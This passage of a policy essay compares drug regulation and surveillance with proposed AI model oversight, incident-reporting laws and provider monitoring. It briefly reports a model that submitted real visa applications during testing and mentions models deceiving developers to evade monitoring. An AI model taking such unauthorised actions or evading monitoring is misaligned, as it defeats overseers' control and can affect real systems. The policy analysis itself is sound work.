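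"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers, but the label is less useful as evidence about drug-style approval, which combines a veto with a required test. In June the government used a veto, but nobody has shown that a test came first. The episode supports the critics' fear that politicians would abuse control over releases. It also shows why drug companies accept the FDA, which must list its reasons for rejecting an application and normally can't withdraw an approval without offering a hearing.

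In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests how the government could publish a standard for review while keeping its assessment methods secret. For decades, export rules stated the encryption key length that triggered a review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An AI rule could likewise state which abilities trigger a review. De Mooy also wants written reasons for decisions, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided.

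De Mooy's most debatable proposal is that a model should go on sale by default if the government runs out of time. The 1938 law had the same rule for drugs, and it puts the burden of proof back on the government whenever its testers are too busy to finish a review in time. It would be safer to let the regulator extend a review, provided it explained each extension publicly and a court could end the extension.

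### Auditors by 31 December

The administration has since asked for outside checks. On 3 December its AI task force met six companies that had signed an accord with the White House in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to set up its own safety-monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

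Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the companies are also to hire their auditors a month before the internal standards have to exist. An auditor with good access could still produce a written finding that other people can dispute, which the June process never did. But that depends on the company publishing the finding.

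### Reports with no denominator

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and companies send the FDA reports of possible side effects, roughly two million a year. Companies must pass on serious and unexpected ones within 15 days, even if they don't think the drug caused them. Reporting is voluntary for everyone else. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

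To turn a count of reports into a rate, the FDA needs to know how many people took the drug and have some idea of how many cases went unreported. For example, before the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield existed, about 51 in every 100,000 American infants got the bowel condition intussusception each year. With 1.5 million doses given, about 15 infants should have developed it by chance within a week of a dose. The CDC had 15 reports when it recommended a pause. That matched the number expected by chance, but officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and that most of the reported cases had begun within a week of a dose.

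Reports can also make a drug look worse than it is. Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, soon drew far more reports of serious bleeding than warfarin, the drug it was meant to replace. But doctors had known for half a century that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had little reason to report another case.

To check, the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel, a monitoring system that Congress ordered in 2007 and that covers more than 100 million people. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records but store them in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same query, and they run it and return totals without handing over patients' files. Because the records include both prescriptions and hospital visits, the FDA can count how many people took a drug and how many of them were later treated in hospital for a side effect. In the first analysis, new users of warfarin bled 1.8 to 2.6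 times as often as new users of dabigatran.

In 2014 a larger FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted for differences between the two groups, found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and bowel. The earlier Sentinel analysis had corrected a false alarm, but it had slightly understated the risk of bleeding.

Reports of AI incidents have the same problem. Suppose that in one month people report 400 harmful answers from Larch, which had two billion conversations, and 40 from a rival that had 50 million. Larch has ten times as many reports but only a quarter as many per conversation. But if Larch's users report 1% of harmful answers and the rival's users, who are mostly professionals, report 10%, the true rates are 20 per million conversations for Larch and 8 for the rival, which makes Larch worse. So even a very long public list of AI incidents can't show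 which model is safer.

### Studies that companies promise and don't finish

Within five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up commitments that Carpenter and Ezell cite for drugs approved in 2008, though some of the rest were long trials that probably could not have finished by then. But once a drug is on sale, its maker has less to gain from a study that might reveal a problem, and patients who can get a prescription have less reason to join a trial.

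Regulators can also be slow to act on a bad result. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't end the approval until 2023, after the company had contested the decision. By then, Congress had given the agency power to require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

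An AI regulator that approved a model on thin evidence, in return for a promise of later studies, should expect similar results. Five years is also far longer than most models stay on sale. The regulator could instead let approval expire unless the developer delivers the evidence. If Larch's approval lasted six months and renewal required a finished study, the developer would lose money by delaying, and nobody would have to win a hearing to end the approval.

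### Three incident-reporting laws compared

Three sets of rules now require, or soon will require, some AI developers to report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025; the EU could enforce the underlying law from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
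| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Public information | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | A yearly report from a new state office | No public count required |

There are no official totals to compare yet, because California's first summary isn't due until 2027 and New York's law hasn't taken effect. California's figures will probably be small. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone is injured or killed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, so lawyers could dispute whether the July attack on Hugging Face would qualify.

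The European code is broader than California's rules. Reportable incidents can include a single death, with a 10-day deadline, or serious damage to one person's health, with a 15-day deadline. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure has a two-day deadline. The code is closer to drug reporting because it can pick up harms that happen one at a time. If a model gave bad advice about feeding infants and 15 of them fell seriously ill, developers wouldn't have to report any of the cases under California's rules.

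Near misses are the largest gap. In October the White House task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force took its first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Nothing in that account suggests that anybody was hurt, so California's injury-based categories would not cover the incident. Yet a regulator would want to know that a model in a test had reached a real government system before a similar model reached something more dangerous.

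If developers had to report every time a model failed to refuse a request it should have refused, officials would receive millions of reports and read almost none. A sensible rule might require reports only when a model took an unauthorised action outside its test environment or plausibly contributed to a serious injury. At present, a company that searches hard for incidents finds more of them and looks worse than one that doesn't search. Developers will report more honestly if reporting promptly lowers the penalty.

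### What providers can see

The provider of a hosted model can know far more about how the model is used than a drug company knows about how its pills are used. It can record every question, answer and tool call, and search those records when it learns of a new danger. Anthropic, for instance, began requiring that customers' data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. A provider can also count total uses, which gives it the denominator for calculating rates of harm that drug regulators lack.

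An AI developer usually can't see what happens to a user after a chat. Someone who asks about chest pain and then closes the chat may have recovered or died. The hospital knows which, but it won't know a chatbot was involved unless somebody mentions it. The FDA's Sentinel system can connect a drug to an injury because the same insurer paid for the prescription and the treatment. No organisation holds both the chat history and the medical record, so an investigator would need the patient's permission to match them.

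The 30-day limit makes slow harms especially hard to trace. Patients who developed the brain infection PML had usually been taking natalizumab for more than a year, and early records kept on Fable's terms would have been deleted long before then. Keeping every conversation for years would seriously intrude on privacy. Providers could keep only the conversations their filters flagged, which would help with known dangers but do little to reveal unexpected ones.

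A regulator could still borrow Sentinel's basic design. It would ask every large provider the same question, such as how many users sought help with a particular toxin last month and how many got it. Each provider would search its own records and return totals. The regulator could then compare rates across providers while the conversations stayed with them.

The regulator would also need to know how many cases providers miss, which it could estimate by planting some. Suppose it uses dummy accounts to send 200 dangerous requests that get past Larch's safeguards, and the provider detects and reports 50 of them, or a quarter. If the provider also reports 30 genuine cases, the true number is probably about 120, as long as real attackers are no better at hiding than the regulator's testers. Drug regulators can't use this method, because they would have to injure patients to test whether doctors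 report the injuries.

When a model's weights are open, no one has complete records of how it is used. The developer can count downloads, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Firms that host open-weight models for other people could keep logs and answer the regulator's questions, so a reporting law should apply to them as well as to developers. When a copy runs on a private computer, only the person running it sees what it does, and someone using it to plan an attack won't file a report. Investigators would have to trace the harm back to the model, perhaps from a computer that police had seized. A year without reports about these private copies would therefore be almost no evidence that they were safe.
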